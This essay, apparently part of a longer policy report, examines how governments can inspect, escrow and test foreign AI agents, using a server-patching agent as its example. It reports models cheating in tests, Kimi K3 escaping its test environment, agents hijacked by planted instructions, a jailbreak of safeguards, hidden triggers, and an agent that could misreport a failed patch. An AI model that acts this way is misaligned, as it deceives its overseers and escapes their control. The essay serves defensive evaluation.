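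Few organisations seem to have used the offer. Kaspersky's *Five years of Transparency* (2023) reports that the company had briefed nearly 60 parties, including regulators and businesses, at the nine centres it had at the time. That is roughly one a month across the network. The company did not report how many of them read any code, and a briefing could be just a presentation. It had spent $7.9 million on the whole transparency programme, which included moving customers' data to Switzerland.

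Kaspersky let visitors review the source code of only its main products until July 2023, when it opened the code of everything that customers install on their own systems. Even if few people come, letting any regulator ask to see the code makes it riskier for a supplier to hide something there. But a visitor sees the product as it is that day, and antivirus software changes constantly. The British centre had dozens of people working on one supplier's products all year and could check later whether a flaw had been fixed.

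Microsoft has run its Government Security Program since 2003. Participating governments can read the source code of Windows and other products online, or at transparency centres in several countries. Microsoft says more than 40 countries and international organisations take part. Participants can look for flaws or unwanted functions, but Microsoft decides which products to include.

Russia and China were among the first to join. China still barred Windows 8 from central government purchases in 2014, and both countries have since tried to replace foreign software in their public offices. Reading the code did not remove their worries about depending on an American company, including what Washington might order it to do.

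### TikTok and its two billion lines of code

TikTok proposed a more ambitious arrangement, called Project Texas. American officials feared that Beijing could use the video app, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, to collect data on Americans or influence what they saw. ByteDance negotiated with the US government for about two years and in August 2022 submitted what it called a final agreement.

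Under the proposal, TikTok would have created a separate American subsidiary, with directors and key managers approved by the government. The American software company Oracle would have stored American users' data and inspected TikTok's source code. ByteDance's engineers would have sent each change to a transparency centre run by Oracle, which had to review it before it could reach the American app. The government could have ordered a temporary shutdown for certain violations.

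The U.S. government (2024) argued in a court declaration that nobody could properly review TikTok's source code. ByteDance had put the code at 2 billion lines, compared with about 50 million for Windows. Oracle estimated that a review would take three years even without the regular changes ByteDance made to the code. ByteDance's proposal nevertheless required Oracle to finish its first review in 180 days. TikTok argued that Oracle could streamline the work with standard industry methods.

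Reviewing 2 billion lines in three years means covering about 1.8 million lines a day, and reviewing them in 180 days means about 11 million. Nobody reads code at either speed, so both figures assume that software does most of the reviewing. The dispute was about how much a largely automated review could miss.

The government also argued that no code review, however good, could show how employees would use the software. TikTok had a feature called "heating", which let employees push a video to more viewers. It had a legitimate commercial use, but employees could also use it to promote whatever Beijing wanted. An inspector reading the code would see how the feature worked, but not which videos someone would promote next year, or why. Viewers would not notice either, because a promoted video looks the same as one that became popular by itself.

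Monitoring data transfers posed a similar difficulty. ByteDance would still have received some information about American users for engineering and business purposes. Oracle could have seen the data leave, but the government knew of no way for Oracle to tell a legitimate transfer from one made for Chinese intelligence.

The government said it could not monitor the agreement fully and so would have had to trust ByteDance, which it did not. It pointed to reports that ByteDance employees had used journalists' IP addresses to track their locations. It also considered its power to shut down the app too narrow. Most of the violations that would have allowed a shutdown were obvious ones, such as running code that Oracle had not reviewed, and the government could not have acted on its intelligence agencies' concerns alone.

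Congress passed a law in 2024 that required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban. TikTok challenged the law, partly by arguing that the proposed agreement was a less drastic solution. The D.C. Circuit (2024) accepted that the agreement would have reduced the risk to some extent, but left it to the government to judge whether that was enough. The court did not investigate the technical questions itself, so its ruling is weak evidence about how well Oracle's review would have worked.

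The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*). The Court noted in its opinion that the algorithm that selects TikTok's videos was developed and maintained in China (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025).

A year later ByteDance completed a deal to put TikTok's American operations into a joint venture with non-Chinese investors. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the arrangement looks much like ByteDance's earlier plan. According to Chain Store Age, the venture must continuously review source code with Oracle's help and retrain the recommendation algorithm on American data. Oracle is also responsible for auditing whether the venture keeps its security commitments, according to a company memo quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

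The US government accepted an inspection similar to the one it had rejected, after other investors had bought stakes. A different president was in office by then, so the change in ownership may not fully explain the decision. But the government's main objection in 2024 was that it would have to trust ByteDance to run the business, and a better code review would not have changed that.

### When a state may demand the code

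Huawei, Kaspersky, Microsoft and TikTok agreed or offered to let outsiders see their code. Trade law may protect a supplier that refuses. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), whose members include Japan, Australia and Britain, forbids governments to demand source code from another member's company as a condition of importing, selling or using its software. The 2020 trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has a similar rule, which also protects algorithms expressed in the code.

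Both rules have large exceptions. The CPTPP rule covers only mass-market software, leaves out software used for critical infrastructure, and lets the parties to a commercial contract agree on access. The North American rule is not limited to mass-market software, but it lets regulators and courts obtain code for a specific investigation, inspection or legal proceeding if they protect it from disclosure. Neither rule applies to government procurement, and both agreements let a state take measures it considers necessary for its essential security.

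The ministry with four hundred servers could therefore insist on seeing its patching agent's code before signing a contract. The rules would matter more if the government wanted to inspect every agent that banks or shops might buy, because it might then have to show that the inspection was specific or that security required it.

These rules also give little protection to the suppliers that host states distrust most. China belongs to neither agreement, and the large Asian trade pact it shares with Japan and Australia does not ban demands for source code. The United States used to promote such bans worldwide but withdrew its support for one in World Trade Organization talks in 2023, to leave room for regulating its own technology companies.

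India has gone furthest towards making code inspection a condition of sale. Since April 2025 it has required makers of internet-connected security cameras to submit their hardware, software and source code to approved laboratories, largely because it feared Chinese spying. In January 2026 Reuters reported that India was also considering requiring smartphone manufacturers to give source code to Indian laboratories for review. Apple, Samsung and other companies objected. The Indian government denied seeking the manufacturers' source code, although Reuters had based its report on government and industry documents.

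The companies have good reasons to object. Their code is valuable to competitors, and an inspector who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of reporting it. The NCSC belongs to an agency that also spies on foreign networks, so Huawei was taking a risk too. Both British security officials and Huawei's own team had to be satisfied with the Banbury building before it could hold the company's code.

### Reading an agent's scaffolding

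Much of this also applies to the scaffolding around an agent's model. An inspector can read its code to find out which tools the model can use, where the scaffolding sends data, what it logs and whether it requires approval before running a dangerous command. The ministry could also compile the code and compare the result with the version on its servers.

AI has made this kind of work much cheaper. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

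A proof of this kind covers every input within its stated limits, whereas a test covers only the inputs the tester tries. For one library, the proofs established that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Memory errors were among the most serious flaws that the British inspectors kept finding in Huawei's products. Such proofs used to take experts years, and the one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

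The ministry can benefit from this without trusting Claude, because an ordinary program, the proof checker, checks each step of the proof and rejects it if any step fails, whoever wrote it. A government could therefore use an American model to write proofs about a Chinese agent's scaffolding, or the reverse. People would still have to check that the proof was about the right property, since a proof that the scaffolding cannot crash does not rule out a feature that secretly copies files to a foreign server.

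For an agent, the most useful proofs would be about which actions the scaffolding blocks. Suppose the ministry wants to be sure that its agent never deletes a log without an administrator's approval. A proof could show that the scaffolding never passes on an unapproved command to delete a log, whatever the model writes. This would hold even if the weights contained a hidden trigger or an outsider hijacked the agent with a malicious email, because the proof assumes nothing about what the model writes.

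This works only if the scaffolding offers the model a short list of well-defined actions. An agent that can run any command on a server has countless ways to delete a log, such as writing a small program to do it. Patching is especially difficult because the agent has to install software, which can do almost anything once it runs. The ministry could allow only packages signed by the original software makers and get a proof that the scaffolding enforces this rule. The agent could still leave server 212 unpatched and report that the installation had failed.

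That last problem resembles "heating" at TikTok. The power to postpone a patch is legitimate, since an administrator may want to delay patches that could break things. The inspector can see that the agent has this power, but when the agent will use it depends on the model's weights, which nobody can read the way they read source code.

| Part of the agent | Can inspectors read it? | What they could learn |
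| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaffolding | Yes | Which actions are possible, what needs approval and where data goes |
| Standing instructions to the model | Yes, if the supplier discloses them | What the supplier told the model to do, but not whether it will obey |
| Training code and data | Partly, because the data is so vast | How the supplier made the model, and perhaps signs of tampering |
| Model weights | No, although they can copy and measure them | Very little about behaviour without running the model |

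A transparency centre for AI models could still be useful for inspecting training records. An inspector might find that a supplier had trained its model on examples of hiding information from a particular government. But a deceptive supplier could leave those examples out of the records. With Huawei, the defence against this was to rebuild the product and compare it with the one supplied. The equivalent check for a model is much harder.

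The British inspectors also learned a lot by running Huawei's equipment on copies of real networks. Inspectors of an agent's model have to use that kind of testing to find out most of what the British inspectors learned from reading Huawei's code.

### Keeping up with new versions

The British centre aimed to examine each product every two years. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and announced Fable 5.2 in November. If a supplier released a new version about every five months, a centre on a two-year cycle would examine roughly one version in five, and it would usually not have examined the model in use.

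Two years was already slow for Huawei, because a patch could change a large part of a product. An agent changes in more places than a base station, since the supplier may update the model, another company may update the scaffolding, and the ministry's own staff may connect new tools. If only the model changes, a proof about the scaffolding remains valid as long as it doesn't rely on assumptions about the model, but inspectors would have to repeat most of their other work.

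Open-weight models are in one respect easier to inspect than Huawei's base stations. Everyone who downloads a particular release can get exactly the same file, whereas Huawei's customers had different versions of what was supposed to be one product. Inspectors in one ministry could therefore examine a release on behalf of all the others, but this advantage disappears once each ministry trains the model further on its own documents.

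Staffing is likely to be a bigger constraint than access. Britain needed 39 people for one supplier and struggled to recruit them, because candidates had to have the right skills and pass vetting. Covering five AI suppliers this way would take nearly 200 people. AI tools would reduce that number, perhaps by a lot, but few governments have even one such team.

The ministry could borrow an idea from Project Texas and refuse to install any new version until inspectors had approved it. This is straightforward when the ministry runs downloaded weights on its own computers. With a hosted model, the supplier would have to keep the old version running during the inspection. Waiting is also risky, since a new version may fix a weakness that attackers already know about. If the ministry adopted only every fifth version, its patching agent could be up to two years older than the models used to attack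 its servers.

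## Using escrow to guard against a supplier's withdrawal

Inspecting a supplier's code doesn't give a state the right to keep using it. The ministry with four hundred servers could examine its patching agent for a year and still suddenly lose access if the supplier withdrew it. Software buyers have long protected themselves against this with escrow, in which a supplier deposits its code with a third party, who releases it to the customer if agreed events occur.

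### How software escrow works

The supplier, the customer and a custodian sign the escrow agreement. The custodian, known in the trade as the escrow agent (not an AI agent), is usually a specialist company. The supplier deposits its source code and whatever someone unfamiliar with the code would need to turn it into a working product, such as build tools, a list of outside components and written instructions. The agreement sets how often the supplier must renew the deposit.

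An untested deposit may be worthless. The cheapest kind of verification only checks that the files are present and readable. In a fuller one, engineers compile the code on a clean machine, install the result and compare it with the product the customer uses. Missing code can make this impossible, as British inspectors found in 2011 when they could not rebuild Huawei's software from the incomplete code they had received.

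An escrow agreement usually lets the customer obtain the deposited material if the supplier goes bankrupt, stops supporting the product or fails to repair serious faults. The customer notifies the custodian, who gives the supplier a fixed period, often a week or two, to object. If the supplier objects, an arbitrator or court decides. After a release, the customer normally gets a licence to run and repair the software for its own purposes but not to sell it.

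Escrow helps a state keep an agent running if its supplier withdraws, but it does not show that the code is safe. A custodian can confirm that the deposited code works by building and running it, but code with a backdoor would pass the same test.

### Microsoft's copies in Switzerland

In April 2025 Microsoft promised European governments something close to escrow for an entire cloud. It said it would keep back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and give European partner companies the legal rights to use them. The partners would take over Microsoft's services if a court required the company to suspend them. Microsoft was already making such arrangements for Bleu in France and for Delos, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP that is building a cloud for Germany's public sector.

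Microsoft also promised to use every legal means to contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and to write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission.

This arrangement differs from ordinary escrow. Microsoft chooses which partners get the rights to the code, so a ministry cannot demand a release itself. In its announcement, Microsoft did not name an independent custodian, set a date for the repository or describe a test in which a partner would build and run the services. It did say that an independent auditor would verify its commitments.

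The mention of a court may be the weakest point. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department cut off two of Anthropic's models with a letter that took effect the same evening, without a judge's involvement. Microsoft could sue over such a letter, but it would probably have to comply unless a judge suspended the order. It's unclear whether the partners could use the Swiss copies in the meantime.

Microsoft has since set up the promised board of European nationals to oversee its European data centres. It has also announced a version of its local cloud software that works without a connection to Microsoft. This may help a ministry more than the repository would, because the ministry would already have the software running. Microsoft's executives reviewed the first year of the commitments and called them a "North Star", according to ITPro's *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments*.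 A rehearsal in which Bleu or Delos ran its services from the deposited code without Microsoft's help would be better evidence of continuity.

### The dispute over the prosecutor's email

European concern grew after a dispute at the International Criminal Court in The Hague. On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider (Quell, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*, May 2025). Khan's British bank accounts were also blocked. Microsoft did not respond to the agency's request for comment.

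Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later denied that the company had ended or suspended services to the court. According to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*, he said Microsoft had stayed in contact with the court to keep services running while Khan's account was being disconnected. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reported that the two sides still disagreed about who had disconnected Khan.

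Both accounts could be largely true, since Khan could have lost his mailbox while the organisation kept its service. Microsoft's Swiss repository would not have helped him, because it is meant to keep a cloud running when Microsoft has to suspend it, and the cloud never stopped. Similarly, one minister or ministry could lose access to an AI agent if the supplier's home state imposed sanctions on them, while the rest of the government kept it. An escrow contract that releases the deposit only when the supplier stops serving everyone would not cover this case.

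### Suppliers and governments can both withhold a model

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview before any government told it to. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to a small group that included Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. It believed a public release would endanger critical infrastructure because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). Withholding a new model takes nothing away from customers, but a supplier could make the same judgement about a model they already use.

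Anthropic then proposed to add about 70 organisations, and the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributes the objection to security concerns and a shortage of computing power. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that about 200 organisations, including the US government, had the preview by June.

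Foreign governments got uneven access. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, the general-release model of the same class, before its launch. The European Commission's AI Office met regularly with Anthropic but could not use the preview, according to TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model*. Anthropic promised the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to the next version, Mythos 5, in June. ENISA received access in September, three months after selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). It already had OpenAI's latest models by then, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

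In between, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not check its users' nationalities. Its other models kept working, and some early testers, including the security company Dragos, could still use the older Mythos Preview.

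The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards with a technique he compared to a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

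Washington exempted some trusted partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored service the next day. But the Commerce Department can withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### Export controls on the deposit itself

The June order also exposed a problem with putting an American model in escrow abroad. It required a licence for any export, re-export or transfer of the two models, as Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Under a similar order, a supplier would need a licence to send weights to a Swiss custodian. If the weights were already in Switzerland, the custodian might need a licence to pass them to the ministry, because American export rules can still apply when a product moves from one foreign country to another.

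Lawyers doubt that the Commerce Department may treat remote use of a model as an export. Mayer Brown points to three earlier advisory opinions in which the department said that using cloud software remotely was not an export. The legal case for controlling model weights is much stronger, and Rozenshtein considers them the cleanest fit for export control law. An escrow deposit would contain the weights, which the American government has the strongest legal grounds to control.

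A ministry could ask the supplier to obtain an export licence that covers both the deposit and its later release. The US government might refuse, or revoke the licence in a crisis. A custodian that does business in the United States would also have a strong reason to wait for permission before releasing the deposit.

China may also restrict suppliers from giving foreign customers copies of their models. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. The draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign ministry could therefore keep renting a Chinese model online, but the supplier might need a licence to give the ministry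 a copy.

The draft would ban some exports outright. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among these the core technology of agents that serve key information infrastructure, defence or core government affairs, presumably China's own. A Chinese company that sold its government a server-patching agent might then be unable to place the same agent in escrow abroad.

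Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, and final rules are to follow. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared.

### What an agent escrow must hold

A traditional deposit is mostly source code. An agent needs several other things, and some of them do not fit in a vault.

| What the ministry needs | What it does | What happens without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
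| Model weights | Determine how the model responds | There is no agent |
| Serving software | Loads the weights onto chips and handles requests | The weights are an unusable file |
| Tool connections | Let the model query servers and install packages | The model can describe a patch but not apply it |
| Standing instructions | Tell the model its task and limits | The agent may behave differently from the one the ministry approved |
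| Safety filters | Block dangerous requests and outputs | The ministry runs a less restricted system than it bought |
| Hardware | Runs the model | Nothing starts |
| Skilled staff | Install, test and repair the system | The first fault may stop it |

The filters are easy to overlook because they are often separate programs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect harmful requests and stop the model from answering them. Anyone who released Fable's weights without the classifiers would hand over a system much closer to Mythos. When a classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a complete deposit would also need that model or a rule for handling blocked requests without it.

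The ministry must have the hardware ready before the supplier withdraws. A model with 500 billion weights, at one byte each, would take up 500 gigabytes, so the ministry would need at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold it. Processing requests takes more memory, so an eight-chip server would be about the minimum for one copy. If the supplier runs the model on chips the ministry cannot buy, somebody must first adapt the serving software to chips it can.

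### The day the supplier is cut off

Suppose the patching agent runs on an American hosted model, and its supplier receives a letter like Anthropic's on the same Friday, at 11:21 p.m. in central Europe. A few hours later, the agent has patched 260 of the 400 servers when its scaffolding sends the latest readings to the model and gets an error message. Server 212 has installed a new package but has not restarted.

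Well-designed scaffolding stops at this point and alerts a person. Staff then have to finish or undo the work on server 212 and suspend the agent's credentials, because an administrator account should not stay open unsupervised. They also have to patch 140 servers by hand, starting with those that attackers can reach from the internet.

On Monday 15 June the ministry asks the custodian to release the deposit. If the contract gives the supplier ten working days to object, the period ends on 29 June. The supplier may have to object, because its government has forbidden the transfer. In the real case, Washington lifted the controls on 30 June, so an ordinary escrow would have been no use even if nobody had objected.

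A contract could shorten the wait for release by making it automatic once a government order has stopped the service for, say, three days. The ministry would still need a server on which it had already run the deposited software.

Switching to another model would have been faster. Anthropic's older models still worked that night, and a ministry that had tested its scaffolding with one of them could have resumed patching in the morning. An older Anthropic model would not have helped if the order had covered everything Anthropic sells, so the second model should preferably come from another supplier, ideally in another country. Escrow becomes worthwhile when the loss lasts for months or the agent is so specialised that no substitute is ready.

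### Keeping the deposit current and secure

Weights do not decay in storage, and an old model can still read the release notes for a new patch and install it. But over time, the makers of the ministry's servers change the commands their software accepts, and attackers discover new ways to manipulate the model.

Anthropic's response to the June order suggests how quickly filters can become outdated. Within about two weeks, the company had trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. A ministry running a released deposit would have had to make such a repair itself. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often, so renewing the deposit could disrupt some of the agent's legitimate work, and the ministry would have to test every renewal.

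The contract should also require the supplier to deposit the version the ministry is using. When ENISA finally received Mythos 5, it still had no access to the newer version 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026). Even if the deposit is current when the supplier withdraws, it will get no new versions afterwards. Version 5.1 appeared within about three months of Mythos 5, and at that pace the deposit would be about four versions behind after a year.

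Frequent renewal makes suppliers more worried about theft. A rival that steals a model's weights can run the model as soon as it has suitable hardware, whereas using stolen source code still takes engineers who understand it. The rival can also leave out the filters and train away the model's refusals. The supplier would have to trust every custodian, and every ministry that has an escrow contract, to guard files that may represent most of the company's value. The supplier's home state would also worry if the model were as capable of hacking as Mythos.

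The supplier can make theft from the vault much harder by encrypting the weights and splitting the key among five parties, so that any three can unlock the deposit but no single party can. But the custodian has to unlock the weights to verify that they run, so each test creates another opportunity to steal them. Once the ministry has the weights, its own administrators could copy them.

Alternatively, the supplier could install a locked standby server in the host state. The ministry could send it requests but could not copy the weights. This would work only if the custodian could start the server without the supplier. Otherwise, the home state could order the supplier to keep it off. Few suppliers seem likely to accept either arrangement for their best model unless the customer is very large.

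### Open weights need no release event

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model already has the weights, the most important part of an escrow deposit. It doesn't have to prove that a release event has occurred or wait for anyone's consent, and it can test the model as often as it likes. The draft Chinese controls exclude technology that is already public, so they should not affect copies that ministries already have. New open releases containing restricted technology may need a licence, although China's commerce ministry says the procedure would be simpler.

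*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that restrictions on American models may push more countries towards this choice. It also reports that some open models are approaching the best closed ones on cybersecurity tests, though closed models still lead in the most difficult work of exploiting flaws.

Routine patching may not need the best model. After the June order, Anthropic tested several weaker models on the task that had alarmed Washington, and all of them could write the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing that Fable had given attackers nothing new. The result still suggests that an older or smaller model can do useful security work, which is what the ministry needs from a standby.

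The ministry could therefore use a hosted model for everyday patching and keep an open-weight model as a standby on its own hardware. One weekend a month, the standby could do the patching while an administrator approved each command. The ministry would have to maintain two sets of instructions and tool connections, and pay for hardware that would be idle most of the time unless several ministries shared it. The standby would also need administrator rights on all four hundred servers, so the ministry would have to vet it as carefully as the agent it replaces.

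## Testing how the agent behaves

Since inspectors can't read the weights, the ministry has to learn what its patching agent will do mostly by running it. It can test whether the agent does the work safely, whether outsiders can hijack it, and whether it hides harmful behaviour. An agent could pass one of these tests and fail another. It could patch a thousand servers without a mistake and still obey an instruction that a stranger had slipped into a patch's release notes, or it could ignore all such instructions but turn harmful when it met a trigger that its supplier had trained into it.

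Ordinary work is easier to test than hijacking or hidden behaviour, because testers can copy the ministry's tasks and count the mistakes. To test for hijacking, they have to invent attacks, so the result depends on how good the attacks are. To find hidden behaviour, they have to search for an input that triggers it. There may be no such input, or somebody may have chosen one that testers would be likely to miss.

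### Whether the agent does the task safely

The ministry could copy forty of its servers onto an isolated network and tell the agent to patch them. It should add ordinary problems, such as a full disk, a package with an invalid signature, a database that must not restart during office hours, and a colleague's request to tidy the logs. The testers would then check whether the agent installed the patches, whether it did anything else, and whether its report was true.

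Testers should check the servers themselves rather than rely on the agent's report. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security-testing company Irregular caught the model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, cheating and violating instructions during testing. A test that scores only the final answer would mark answers obtained by cheating as correct.

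The best-known government tests of foreign models come from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models. In an assessment published on 17 September 2026, CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model at hacking (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The table lists CAISI's earlier evaluations, newest first.

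| Published | Chinese models | Main comparison models | Main capability result | Hijacking result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23 July 2026 (with Britain) | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 and the leading US models | Well below the US models at hacking, above GLM-5.2 | None reported |
| 8 July 2026 | GLM-5.2, with Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 in the security tests | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 | GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, released six months earlier | No public attack hijacked GLM-5.2 |
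| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the US frontier | None reported |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | None reported |
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark | Hijacked 12 times as often as US frontier models |

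Most of these tests measure what a model can do, not whether it does it safely. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers had the model attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network had no defenders and the testers had built in a way through, so real attacks would be harder.

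For the ministry, an agent's skill at exploiting flaws is mostly evidence of how much damage it could do if it were hijacked or malicious. That skill also helps the agent understand which patches are urgent, so the ministry can't simply choose the weakest model.

An episode the following month is better evidence about safety. During a performance test by outside researchers, Kimi K3 escaped its test environment and reached the open internet. The researcher who reported it called the model "very good at following a goal by any means necessary", according to Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives committee on China. The episode is a reason to give the patching agent tasks it can't complete honestly and see what it does. It isn't a reason to prefer one country's models, because American agents have broken out of test environments too.

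The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 also showed why a ministry shouldn't rely on a supplier's own scores. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that are not public. On one of the private benchmarks, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On a well-known public benchmark, the scores were 74 and 81 per cent. A model may have been trained on the questions in a public benchmark, which isn't possible when the questions are unpublished.

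An agent's behaviour can also vary with the language it works in. When CAISI asked Kimi K2 Thinking about politically sensitive subjects, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. Political answers have little to do with patching software, but a model whose behaviour varies this much with language could pass a safety test in English and do worse when handling a ministry's documents in Hungarian.

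### Whether outsiders can hijack it

A stranger can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads. The ministry's administrators should worry about this more than about jailbreaking, in which the user persuades a model to break its own rules. The administrators are the users, and they have little reason to jailbreak their own agent.

The newest published hijacking tests are in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI gave each model a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, and hid malicious instructions in them. It tried 31 publicly available attacks on a practice set, picked the most effective one for each model and malicious task, and then measured how often it worked on new cases. GLM-5.2 resisted all of the attacks.

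CAISI then used an automated system that kept inventing attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. The test used only one malicious task and one way of delivering it, so the ranking could change with another task.

The comparison slightly favours the American models because they ran with their suppliers' filters, while the Chinese models ran with none. CAISI chose this setup because downloaded weights come without filters. It fairly represents a careless deployment, but a ministry that filtered incoming text itself might close part of the gap.

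Hijacking was much easier in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one test the older R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 4 per cent for American models. GLM-5.2 comes from a different company and the tests may not be comparable, but its result suggests that Chinese open-weight models don't have to be this easy to hijack.

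A perfect score against known attacks should not reassure the ministry much. In CAISI's earlier experiments on an Anthropic model, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and attacks written for that model raised the rate to 81 per cent. CAISI has also reported on a public competition in which hundreds of people attacked 13 leading models and hijacked every one. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent against the least resistant.

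Even a 0.5 per cent success rate is high when an attacker can easily make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.5 per cent chance, an attacker who sent 200 booby-trapped messages would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. The attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists a message once will probably resist it again, but the attacker can learn from each failure. No model yet resists attacks well enough to make limits on the agent's rights unnecessary.

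### A rival state as judge

A ministry in a third country has to decide how far to believe an American agency about Chinese models, and the agency's own minister has given the ministry reason to hesitate. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". He oversees both the testers and the officials who impose bans, since his department also banned Kaspersky and suspended Anthropic's models.

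The most detailed attack on the evaluation is *The Demonization of DeepSeek* by Hartford, who develops open models with few restrictions. He calls the evaluation a political hit piece. He says that the testers found no backdoor, spyware or data leak in DeepSeek's weights, and that they conflated the risks of DeepSeek's online service with those of a downloaded copy. He also objects that outsiders can't repeat tests on private benchmarks.

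He is right that the published tests found no backdoor, although they weren't designed to find one. He is wrong that the testers compared DeepSeek with no other open models, because they included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. His point about private benchmarks is harder to settle. Keeping the questions private stops suppliers from training on them, as the DeepSeek V4 results suggest, but it also means that outsiders have to trust the people who mark the answers.

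Some of the agency's later results favour Chinese models, which suggests that it isn't inventing results to suit its government. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek cost more to use than a comparable American model, but by May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. In July it reported that no public attacks had succeeded against GLM-5.2.

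A more serious worry is that officials may choose which of the agency's reports appear, which could make the overall picture misleading even if every published number is accurate. In April 2026 the White House removed the agency's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, and in June the administration stopped the agency from publishing model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as a pause while officials carried out a new executive order. The pause can't have been complete for long, because the GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July. Khanna complains that the agency has also stopped publishing its findings on censorship in Chinese models.

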